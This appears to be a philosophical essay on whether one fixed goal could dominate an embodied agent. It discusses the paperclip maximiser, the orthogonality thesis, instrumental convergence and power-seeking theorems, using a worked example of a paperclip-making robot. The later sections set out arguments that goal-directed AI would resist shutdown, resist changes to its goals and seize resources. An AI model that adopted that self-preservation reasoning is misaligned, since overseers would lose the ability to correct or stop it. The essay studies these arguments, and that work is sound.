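# Can a single fixed goal dominate the behaviour of an agent with a body?

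## The question and the terms it needs

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It describes a machine far more intelligent than any human that has the sole aim of making paperclips and uses everything within its reach to make them. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to ask how much of an agent's behaviour one fixed goal can govern. The question gets harder when the agent has a body, because a body runs low on energy, wears out, and reacts to heat or a shove in ways unrelated to that goal.

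In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. He used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In a separate passage, he explained that such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then start turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

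Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) widened the goal to the total number of paperclips in the machine's "future lightcone", the whole region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. Bostrom also described machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate digits of pi for ever. The paper named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It also named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. The paperclip machine illustrates both, since its goal is trivial and yet gives it a reason to take over the planet.

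Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. A wiki history, Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer*, credits a mention by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list around 2003. It also records a disagreement about what the example shows. Many readers think the story concerns a machine told to make paperclips, and in Bostrom's version the paperclips do come from a design error. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which people give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human.

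Critics who start from embodied cognition, the study of how bodies and surroundings shape thought, doubt that either route leads to a machine with a single ruling goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) accepts that creatures pursue goals but denies that a rigid goal could determine all of an agent's decisions while the agent stayed flexible enough to cope with a complicated world. He argues that a living creature has many values, that different circumstances trigger different ones, and that a value that was outweighed a moment ago can take over, as when a twig cracks and an approaching animal turns and runs. The embodiment objection is the general claim that a body's dispositions, its learned habits and the feedback it gets from its environment would keep any one value from dominating. Bostrom had already granted part of this in 2003, when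 he wrote that human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, might not have a top goal at all. The two sides therefore more or less agree about people, but they disagree about whether a machine has to resemble people in this respect.

### A robot that makes paperclips

A modest machine is easier to reason about than a superintelligence. For example, a wheeled robot might make 10 paperclips an hour, work for 8 hours on a full battery and then need 2 hours at a charging dock. Each 10-hour cycle yields 80 paperclips, an average of 8 an hour, or 192 a day. If the robot never docked, it would make 80 paperclips and then stop because its battery was empty.

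A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, which for this robot is making paperclips. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Charging is an instrumental goal for this robot because two hours at the dock produce no paperclips but make the next 80 possible.

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, multiply the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

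EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose it is the robot's last shift before the factory closes. The robot can run its motor at normal speed and make 80 paperclips for certain, or run it hot, with an even chance of making 200 and an even chance of burning out before it makes any. If utility is simply the number of paperclips, the normal speed has an expected utility of 80 and the hot motor has one of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100, so a maximiser runs the motor hot.

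Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a definition of this kind for its imaginary machine, but also counts how long each paperclip lasts. Utility rises linearly with the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one exists, over the lifetime of the universe. The machine can have limited computing power, because it only has to prefer, among the actions it has examined, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. This matters because one of Heylighen's main complaints is that no physical computer could evaluate every option.

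No amount is enough for a maximiser, and this can be true even when its goal looks modest. Bostrom's 2012 example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99 per cent sure that it counted correctly and that all 32 meet the specification. Checking again might raise that to 99.9 per cent. The gain is tiny, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it checks again and acquires more resources to check with. A homeostatic goal, by contrast, is to keep some quantity, such as body temperature, near a target, so that too much is as bad as too little. An agent whose only goal is to keep a room near a target temperature has a reason to stop heating it once it is warm enough.

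Two further terms cover behaviour that need not be explained by a goal. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain conditions, whether or not anyone designed it. For example, if its left wheel is slightly worn, the robot has a disposition to drift left on smooth floors. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers without a new estimate of what the response will achieve.

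Dispositions are easily confused with instrumental goals, partly because of the vocabulary. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called tendencies such as self-preservation "basic drives", and Bostrom objected that the word suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because they can foresee what happens if they don't. The robot might likewise go to the dock because it has worked out that docking means more paperclips, or it might go only because a low battery reading triggers a turn towards the dock. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases until docking stopped being useful. In the last hour before the factory closes, a robot that calculates would stay at its bench, while one that reacts to the battery reading would leave to charge.

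### What it takes for a goal to dominate

A goal dominates when the agent's behaviour follows it in nearly every conflict with the agent's other tendencies, over time and across situations. Those tendencies can be numerous and strong, as long as the goal nearly always overrides them. In his defence of orthogonality, Bostrom needs only this kind of dominance when he supposes an agent with standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength".

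Leaving the bench every 8 hours to charge interrupts the robot's work, but it doesn't conflict with the goal, because the robot charges in order to make more paperclips. The trip is therefore no evidence against dominance. A habit can conflict with the goal. Suppose that in an earlier job, with a weaker battery, the robot got used to docking after every 4 hours of work and staying for the full 2 hours. If it still does this, it makes 40 paperclips every 6 hours, or 160 a day, which is 32 fewer than the 192 it could make. The goal has prevailed over the habit if the robot drops the habit once the loss becomes apparent, but not if it is still docking every 4 hours a year later, however elaborate its other plans for paperclips are.

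A goal also has to prevail more than once to dominate. Heylighen gives the example of people who eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. Which side prevails depends on how hungry they are, so neither the wish to lose weight nor the urge to eat dominates. The phrase "nearly every" in the definition is loose. A robot that always backs away from hot surfaces, and so makes one fewer paperclip a month, has a reflex that its goal never overrides, but it would still be odd to deny that the goal dominates. It would be less odd if the factory floor were hot every afternoon, because the reflex would then interrupt the robot's work much more often.

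To refute the claim that one goal could dominate an embodied agent's behaviour, critics must therefore show both that such agents have many tendencies and that some of these tendencies often override the goal, even when the agent can see that this hinders the goal.

### How much of a body

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as embodied to the extent that its sensors, its actuators (the parts that move things) and its way of choosing actions are part of the environment, so that events there can alter them. A simulated agent that learns from rewards meets this condition only in a minimal, formal sense, because what happens in the simulation changes how it chooses. An agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp meets it more fully. Living organisms meet it most fully, because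 the physical world can rearrange any part of them. Three grades of embodiment are enough for the question of dominance.

The lowest is software that acts through devices, such as a program in a data centre that runs the machines in a paperclip factory over a network. Heylighen observes that such a system just stops when its power fails. Staff and hardware maintain the electricity supply, which plays no role in the system's decisions. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that software agents can also switch bodies or copy themselves exactly. Such an agent may have little reason to protect any particular machine, and the survival of its goal may matter more to it than the survival of the hardware.

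The next case is a robot with its own sensors and motors, like the paperclip robot. Its battery drains as it works, and a bent axle changes what the command "go forward" does. But the robot doesn't have to do anything to maintain most of its body. Heylighen describes robot bodies as hard, inert material that needs only electricity. If the paperclip robot's battery runs out in a corridor, somebody can carry it to the dock and it will resume where it left off.

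A self-maintaining body, which must keep acting to preserve or rebuild itself, is at the top. Organisms have such bodies, but most robots do not. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes to its body can damage its ability to maintain itself, and mortal if it can enter a state from which it cannot recover and no outside reset will restore it. Ali Hossaini, of King's College London, makes a similar distinction between organisms, which harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, and current autonomous systems, which pursue only the goals that others assign to them.

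What counts as a body affects which agents the embodiment objection covers. Some of its evidence comes from animals, whose bodies maintain themselves, and applying that evidence to a robot with a battery takes a further step. Heylighen himself thinks that a robotic body would not supply the intrinsic values that organisms have. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that choosing actions in physical space does not differ in principle from choosing them in a more abstract space such as language. If they are right, wheels and motors alone will not make the difference that the critics expect a body to make.

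### Four questions

Arguments about the paperclip maximiser often slide between four questions, and an answer to one seldom settles the others.

The orthogonality thesis bears on whether an agent with one dominant goal is possible at all. Bostrom limited the thesis in a footnote, noting that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that their existence involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal.

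Could anyone build such an agent with a body? Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* treats impractical theoretical agents separately from ones that could physically exist. His example of the theoretical kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a decision-maker that no real computer could run. AIXI has no battery to charge and no parts that can break, so the fact that it can be defined mathematically is weak evidence about the robot. Heylighen's complaint about computation is also relevant here.

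Would training produce an agent with a single fixed goal? In Bostrom's 2003 scenario, programmers write the goal in. Developers of current AI systems mostly adjust a network in response to feedback, and then have to investigate what goal, if any, it has ended up with. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* bases its argument on this difference. It fully accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser exists among all possible minds, which it calls "logical orthogonality". It disputes "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals remain the plausible end point after realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition.

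That second label does not distinguish what training produces from what lasts, and these can differ. The paperclip robot might leave the factory with one dominant goal and lose it over a year of accumulating habits. It might also leave with a dozen competing tendencies and, if it were clever enough, get rid of all but one. Whether an agent with one dominant goal would keep it is therefore a separate question. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would, because an agent whose top goal is X has no reason to start wanting Y if it sees that doing so would make X less likely. He recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because a friendly goal would then last. But his argument applies to an agent with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", and he accepted that it need not apply to human beings. It also addresses only whether an agent would keep a single ruling goal, and leaves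 open how an agent with a body and many tendencies would acquire one.

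## The case that intelligence can serve any goal

The usual argument that an agent could be dominated by a single goal starts from a narrow idea of intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill is useful whatever the ends are. A robot that makes paperclips has to predict how long its battery will last and how hot its motor will get, and it would have to predict the same things if it made staples.

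Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, and each point on this graph represents an agent that could logically exist.

The "more or less" in the thesis allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also allows that an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to the processes that make its decisions, which takes computing power. None of these exceptions rules out making paperclips as a goal, but the last one matters for a robot. If its memory contains the instruction "make paperclips" while reflexes that respond to heat and battery charge steer its wheels,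 it is doubtful that making paperclips is its goal.

### Reason and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, a machine could believe that turning people into paperclips is wrong and still do it, as long as it had no desire to avoid doing wrong. An obvious objection to the thesis that intelligence can serve any goal would then fail, because it assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe this was wrong and that the belief would make it stop.

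Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true without it. A very intelligent agent might never acquire the kind of belief that motivates by itself. Engineers might be able to build a powerful system in which nothing corresponds to a belief or a desire. Or beliefs might motivate the agent, but its standing desires might be strong enough to override them. Dominance requires desires that strong, but Bostrom simply assumes them. A critic who thinks that a body prevents any one desire from becoming so strong will want an explanation of how one could.

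Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because a defender can classify any faculty that leads agents to better goals as part of rationality instead of intelligence.

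### From possible to easy

Armstrong begins his defence by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

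Armstrong's opponents expect a clever enough machine to work out the right morality and follow it. In a note to an online draft, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced them to argue for this instead of assuming it. He does this mainly by spelling out what they would have to believe. If no efficient real-world agent could have some goal G, then a being with unlimited resources that wanted G could not design one. A human society could not design one either, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years. Neither training nor evolution could produce such an agent. A rich society that badly wanted G also could not achieve it by its own efforts, which Armstrong thinks goes against everything we know about human nature.

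This argument is persuasive for paperclips, since a rich society could surely make enormous numbers of them if it had to. But an agent can be very good at making paperclips without wanting only paperclips. The being with unlimited resources might discover that the best paperclip-maker has a fear of heat and some curiosity about new alloys. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and this machine would pass. That is enough for the goal to dominate the machine's behaviour, but it doesn't show that an agent with no other tendencies would work as well.

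Armstrong says his arguments make it more likely that people could build such agents, but do not prove it. In one of his designs, a simple component measures a machine's paperclip output and threatens to erase the rest of the machine. People with a gun to their head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the machine might put the same effort into making paperclips. This is an odd design for a defender of single goals, because the machine obeys only as long as it values its own survival above everything else.

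His argument from oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each available action and choose the one that led to the most paperclips, so the pair would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. The argument does assume that engineers can separate the ability to predict from the goals it serves, which some critics deny.

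These arguments support the weak version of the thesis, that such agents can exist. On the strong version, such agents also pose no extra difficulty, by which Yudkowsky means that they needn't be twisted, inefficient or defective in their ability to reflect on themselves. The strong version may have exceptions. The goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime can be stated briefly, but a mind that had to protect one false belief about arithmetic might be awkward to build.

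For the paperclip robot, the weak version implies that some arrangement of program and parts would make the paperclip goal prevail in nearly every conflict, but not that anybody could find that arrangement. The strong version implies that an engineer who could build an equally capable robot with some other goal could build this one too, with no extra work beyond defining paperclips and working out how to make them. Flat batteries and bent axles would affect both robots equally. But suppose that any body capable enough for the job came with strong tendencies to protect itself, and that engineers had to suppress these if the goal was making paperclips but not if it was keeping the robot in good repair. The strong version would then be false for robots, while the weak version could still be true.

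Armstrong does not address this possibility in his defence. He defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average human, and suggests counting only tasks that someone could do over the internet, to avoid worrying about robot bodies.

### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis when "intelligence" means skill at reaching given goals. They object to combining it with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They argue that people who make this second claim have in mind a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. If "intelligence" means something different in each claim, the claims do not form a valid argument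 that AI threatens human survival.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that realises it could win more games if it controlled the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon say this computer must already be thinking beyond the chessboard, as the general thinks beyond the battle, and ask why it would not also wonder whether winning at chess matters. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They find it arbitrary that defenders of the thesis expect this program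 to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) thinks that all intelligence is instrumental. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on their list, but he distinguishes considering a proposition from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. One proposition on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. "Everything else being equal" includes the number of wins, so the proposition is false, and a very intelligent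 machine will reject it.

Häggström reasons about final goals much as Bostrom did about top goals. A paperclip maximiser that asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström's exception is a maximiser held by a more powerful captor. The captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, but will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

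This explains how a machine could reflect on a trivial goal and still keep it, which Müller and Cannon doubted. It also assumes that the machine has a single final goal to measure everything by. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have had paperclip maximisation as its final goal. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending. He accepts that the theory would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on, but he doubts that such truths exist.

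Häggström says that humans lack clear insight into their final goals, and he leaves open whether they have any. A robot like this would have no fixed standard by which to judge paperclips, so it might not fit his argument. His reply does not rule out an intelligent robot of this kind.

### Does "paperclip" say enough?

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that "maximise paperclips" is a definite goal. He asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. He also asks about ordinary paperclips that will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people, into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less dangerous. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but Petersen thinks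 the machine would have to learn the answers to many others.

It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal. It can learn instrumental goals by checking whether they help with something else. Mining ore, for example, is worth doing if it leads to more wire. But if the machine corrects its final goal against some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and would not count as learning. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. On this view, much practical reasoning consists of making vague aims definite until they fit with one another and with the agent's beliefs. For example, a machine whose goal both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict somehow.

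Petersen then argues that a coherent machine has to plan together with its future versions. Because software can copy and divide itself, no sharp line separates those versions from the machine's successors, or the machine itself from the designers who came before it. The machine would therefore treat its designers' intentions as relevant to its goal, and would aim for useful paperclips. By the same reasoning, it would eventually take everyone's goals into account, which he regards as close to ethics.

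Petersen returns to the man who ignores Tuesdays, using a version by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that some final goals lead to bad planning. If so, Bostrom cannot fully separate the quality of an agent's goals from its skill in pursuing them. Hortense's goal also clearly fails to dominate her behaviour, since a different aim takes over every Tuesday.

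Coherence may not lead to good goals, however. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also admits that his argument doesn't cover simple goals that a machine doesn't need to learn. For example, programmers might specify an object's alloy, shape and range of sizes to exact tolerances, and leave the machine to work out how to make as many as possible.

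One such goal would be enough for the weak version of the thesis. Petersen's objection is stronger against the idea that a trivial goal must be simple to install. Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI that wanted only to count sand grains or make paperclips than one with human-like values. He may well be right, but human-like values are so hard to install that an easier goal could still be difficult.

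The difficulty gets worse when a robot has to recognise paperclips with its own sensors. Petersen points out that a machine rewarded for camera images of a big pile of paperclips might learn to stare at photographs of one. A machine that relied on signals from several senses would be harder to fool, but it would have to trade those signals off, sometimes neglecting one to satisfy the others. He thinks humans evolved roughly this solution, with separate rewards for eating and mating. If he is right, engineers who want to give a robot one goal about the outside world might have to start by giving it several.

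### Would a trivial goal survive?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that a trivial goal takes effort to keep. The machine has to preserve the concept of a paperclip whenever it revises its understanding of physics, keep treating paperclips as ultimate after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake avoid this effort, so they should win a long competition. The essay takes this idea from the writer Nick Land, who thinks that self-preservation, resources and greater capability begin as means and become ends.

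The essay draws its evidence mostly from human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore their surroundings, which eventually led them to map the cosmic microwave background. The essay argues that if intelligence changed human drives that much, nobody should expect it to leave a machine's goal unchanged.

Defenders of orthogonality answer that they never denied this. They understand the strong version as a claim about what a builder with a deep understanding of intelligence could make from scratch, and they accept that competition favours some goals over others. That is a fair answer, but it means the thesis can't be used as a forecast. A more direct reply, which the essay itself discusses, is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and hoard computers "for now" because both will mean more paperclips later. The essay responds that this leaves open whether the arrangement would hold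 up under long reflection and in situations nobody foresaw. That is true, but an analogy with human culture is not much evidence that the arrangement would break down.

It is also unclear whether competition rewards intelligence as such. A commenter on the essay mentioned ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans to rule the universe, but most robots won't be either. A factory owner who scraps the less productive machines is selecting for paperclip production, and a robot that cared more about improving its mind would be among the first scrapped.

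The essay says the strongest objection to its view is that a machine with a trivial goal might win once and then prevent any further competition. It answers that keeping such a position would take constant, difficult thought. That seems right, but a paperclip maximiser would have every reason to do that thinking. The essay also lists findings that would count against its view, such as capable models preserving their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes, or agents with narrow targets regularly beating agents that optimise for intelligence.

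Jessica Taylor takes a more moderate position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the "diagonality thesis", her name for the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She notes that formal theories of ideal agents leave the utility function open, so they give no reason to expect convergence. She objects to strong orthogonality because real agents do not divide into a part for values, which greater intelligence leaves alone, and a part for beliefs, which it improves. Goals are made of concepts, which change as an agent learns.

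The mathematics of expected utility has a related feature. On its last shift, the paperclip robot chose the hot motor because an even chance of 200 paperclips was worth 100 to it, against 80 for normal speed. Imagine a second robot that thinks the motor has an 80 per cent chance of standing the heat. It also cares less about paperclips if the motor is a good one, counting each as 0.625, and more if the motor is a bad one, counting each as 2.5. Its sums are:

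Normal speed: 0.8 × (80 × 0.625) + 0.2 × (80 × 2.5) = 80

Hot motor: 0.8 × (200 × 0.625) + 0.2 × 0 = 100

The two robots have different beliefs and values, but they get the same totals, so they will make the same choice. Somebody who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart, but this doesn't show that learning would change what either robot wanted.

Taylor's claim is about that kind of change. A defender can reply that when a robot learns new physics, only the description of its goal changes, and the robot translates the old goal into the new terms as faithfully as it can. This reply works well for ordinary bent wire but less well for Petersen's simulated paperclips, where two translations might be equally faithful and lead to very different behaviour.

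### What gets built

Häggström passes on Armstrong's suggestion that, if agents do revise their final goals, an agent's goal can be pictured as a point moving through the space of all possible goals. Orthogonality suggests that the point could settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent had to discover and obey one true morality, there would be only one place to settle. The number of settling places might also fall between these extremes, and designers would then need to find out which starting goals lead to which places.

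These arguments don't show which combinations of intelligence and goals people will actually build. Every point on Bostrom's graph could be possible even if nearly all real machines fell in one corner. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly move from saying any combination is possible to expecting almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Armstrong draws a more modest conclusion. He expects the first AIs to come from particular teams whose methods aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to those teams mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

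The orthogonality thesis doesn't favour single goals over mixtures. Armstrong suggests merging two agents into one that negotiates between their goals, and expects little or no loss of efficiency. By the same reasoning, a robot that weighs making paperclips against keeping its battery charged and its body undamaged is just as possible as one that would sacrifice both to make more paperclips. Heylighen rejects the thesis, but he could accept its weak version and still argue that having a body makes a robot far more likely to balance several goals.

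## The case that one goal would take over the agent's other needs

A robot whose only goal is to make paperclips will still keep its battery charged, because it can't make them with a flat one. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises this point to other goals and needs. If the thesis is right, an agent with a single goal will meet its body's needs for the sake of that goal, so the needs don't have to compete with it.

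In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He expected such tendencies in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

### Four things that help with most goals

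Self-preservation is the simplest case. A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play while it is switched off, so it should try to stay on. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily understood this. Bostrom adds that the argument requires a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent with such a goal has a reason to survive to help achieve it, even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

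The agent also has a reason to keep its goal. In the example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) mentions exceptions, including an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage space and one that acquires a taste for revenge to make its threats credible. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

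Self-improvement helps because its benefits last. A chess robot that finds a faster algorithm will play better in every later game. A botched change could do lasting damage too, so Omohundro expects such a machine to study itself carefully before changing anything. Bostrom is more cautious about the value of intelligence, which takes time and effort to acquire and may be of little use to an agent with reliable expert advice. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

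Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy, so resources are useful too. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences and bigger computers. But this depends on how easily the agent can get them, and he accepts that agents without the right technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may gain nothing by expanding. The paperclip robot can bend only a limited amount of wire in a shift, so a few extra tonnes wouldn't help it and would block its way to the dock.

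### What happens to the battery

Over 100 hours, the robot makes 80 paperclips if it never recharges and 800 if it does. A pure paperclip maximiser therefore spends a fifth of its time at the dock, although charging is not one of its final goals.

In the same way, the robot will stop work to repair itself, although it has no desire to be in good condition. Suppose a worn bearing will halve its output after the first 50 hours, and fixing it takes one 10-hour cycle. Without the repair, the robot makes 400 paperclips in the first half and 200 in the second, a total of 600. With the repair, it makes 400 in the first half, loses one cycle, and makes 320 in the remaining four, a total of 720.

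The difference between valuing survival as a means and valuing it as a rival goal shows up when surviving would mean fewer paperclips. Suppose the factory buys a newer robot that makes 12 paperclips an hour but has no battery, and the old robot's battery fits it. If the old robot hands over its battery at the start of the 100 hours, the newer one makes 960 paperclips instead of the old one's 800. A maximiser that counts paperclips regardless of who makes them will give up its battery and stop for good. A robot that also valued survival for its own sake might keep the battery.

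Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes this relation with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only because of an end. The robot needs to charge to keep making paperclips. But Fourie notes that the materials of a manufactured object keep their own properties. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, whatever people use it for, and electronic parts heat up and degrade whatever task the machine has.

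That second observation limits the argument. Charging can be a means to making paperclips, but a tendency to drift left on smooth floors isn't a means to anything, and the robot can only correct it or put up with it. Instrumental convergence explains how a body's needs could come to serve a single goal, but not what would happen to dispositions that serve no purpose. The argument also assumes that the robot can work out in time which of its needs matter, which Heylighen doubts.

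The calculation also starts with a robot that already chooses by counting paperclips. Omohundro gives a reason why an agent with a messier set of tendencies might come to choose more like this robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive round in circles, wasting time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. Omohundro expects a machine that can modify itself to find and remove all its inconsistencies, including those nobody has exploited yet, if this doesn't take too many resources.

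Bostrom doubts that agents always face strong pressure to make their beliefs follow the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose beliefs don't, but an agent that never bets may lose little by having such beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

Consistency doesn't require a single goal. A robot could score each outcome by the number of paperclips made, plus 200 if the robot itself is still running at the end. It would then keep its battery, because 800 plus 200 is more than 960. Its preferences are consistent and it maximises expected utility, but it still values survival for its own sake. So Omohundro's argument gives agents a reason to settle how much each aim is worth, but no reason to keep only one.

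### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad explains their result before criticising it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). A small decision tree for the robot shows the idea:

- Switch off
  - stay off for good
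- Stay on
  - make paperclips for good
  - make staples for good
  - sweep the floor for good

Suppose we don't know which of the four endings the robot prefers. There are 24 ways to assign them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and staying off has the highest value in 6 of them. A robot that cares only about the ending and always chooses the best one will therefore stay on in the other 18 cases. It has to be on to reach three of the four endings, so it will do this even if it has nothing against being off.

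Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and V(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there by following the best plan. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. E is the average over possible reward functions, which assign a reward to each state. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

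Suppose the reward for each state in the tree is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Being off then has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. A robot that has stayed on and can still choose between three endings has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

The theorem extends this to larger decision problems. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach in other ways, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means that if we shuffle any set of rewards among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other.

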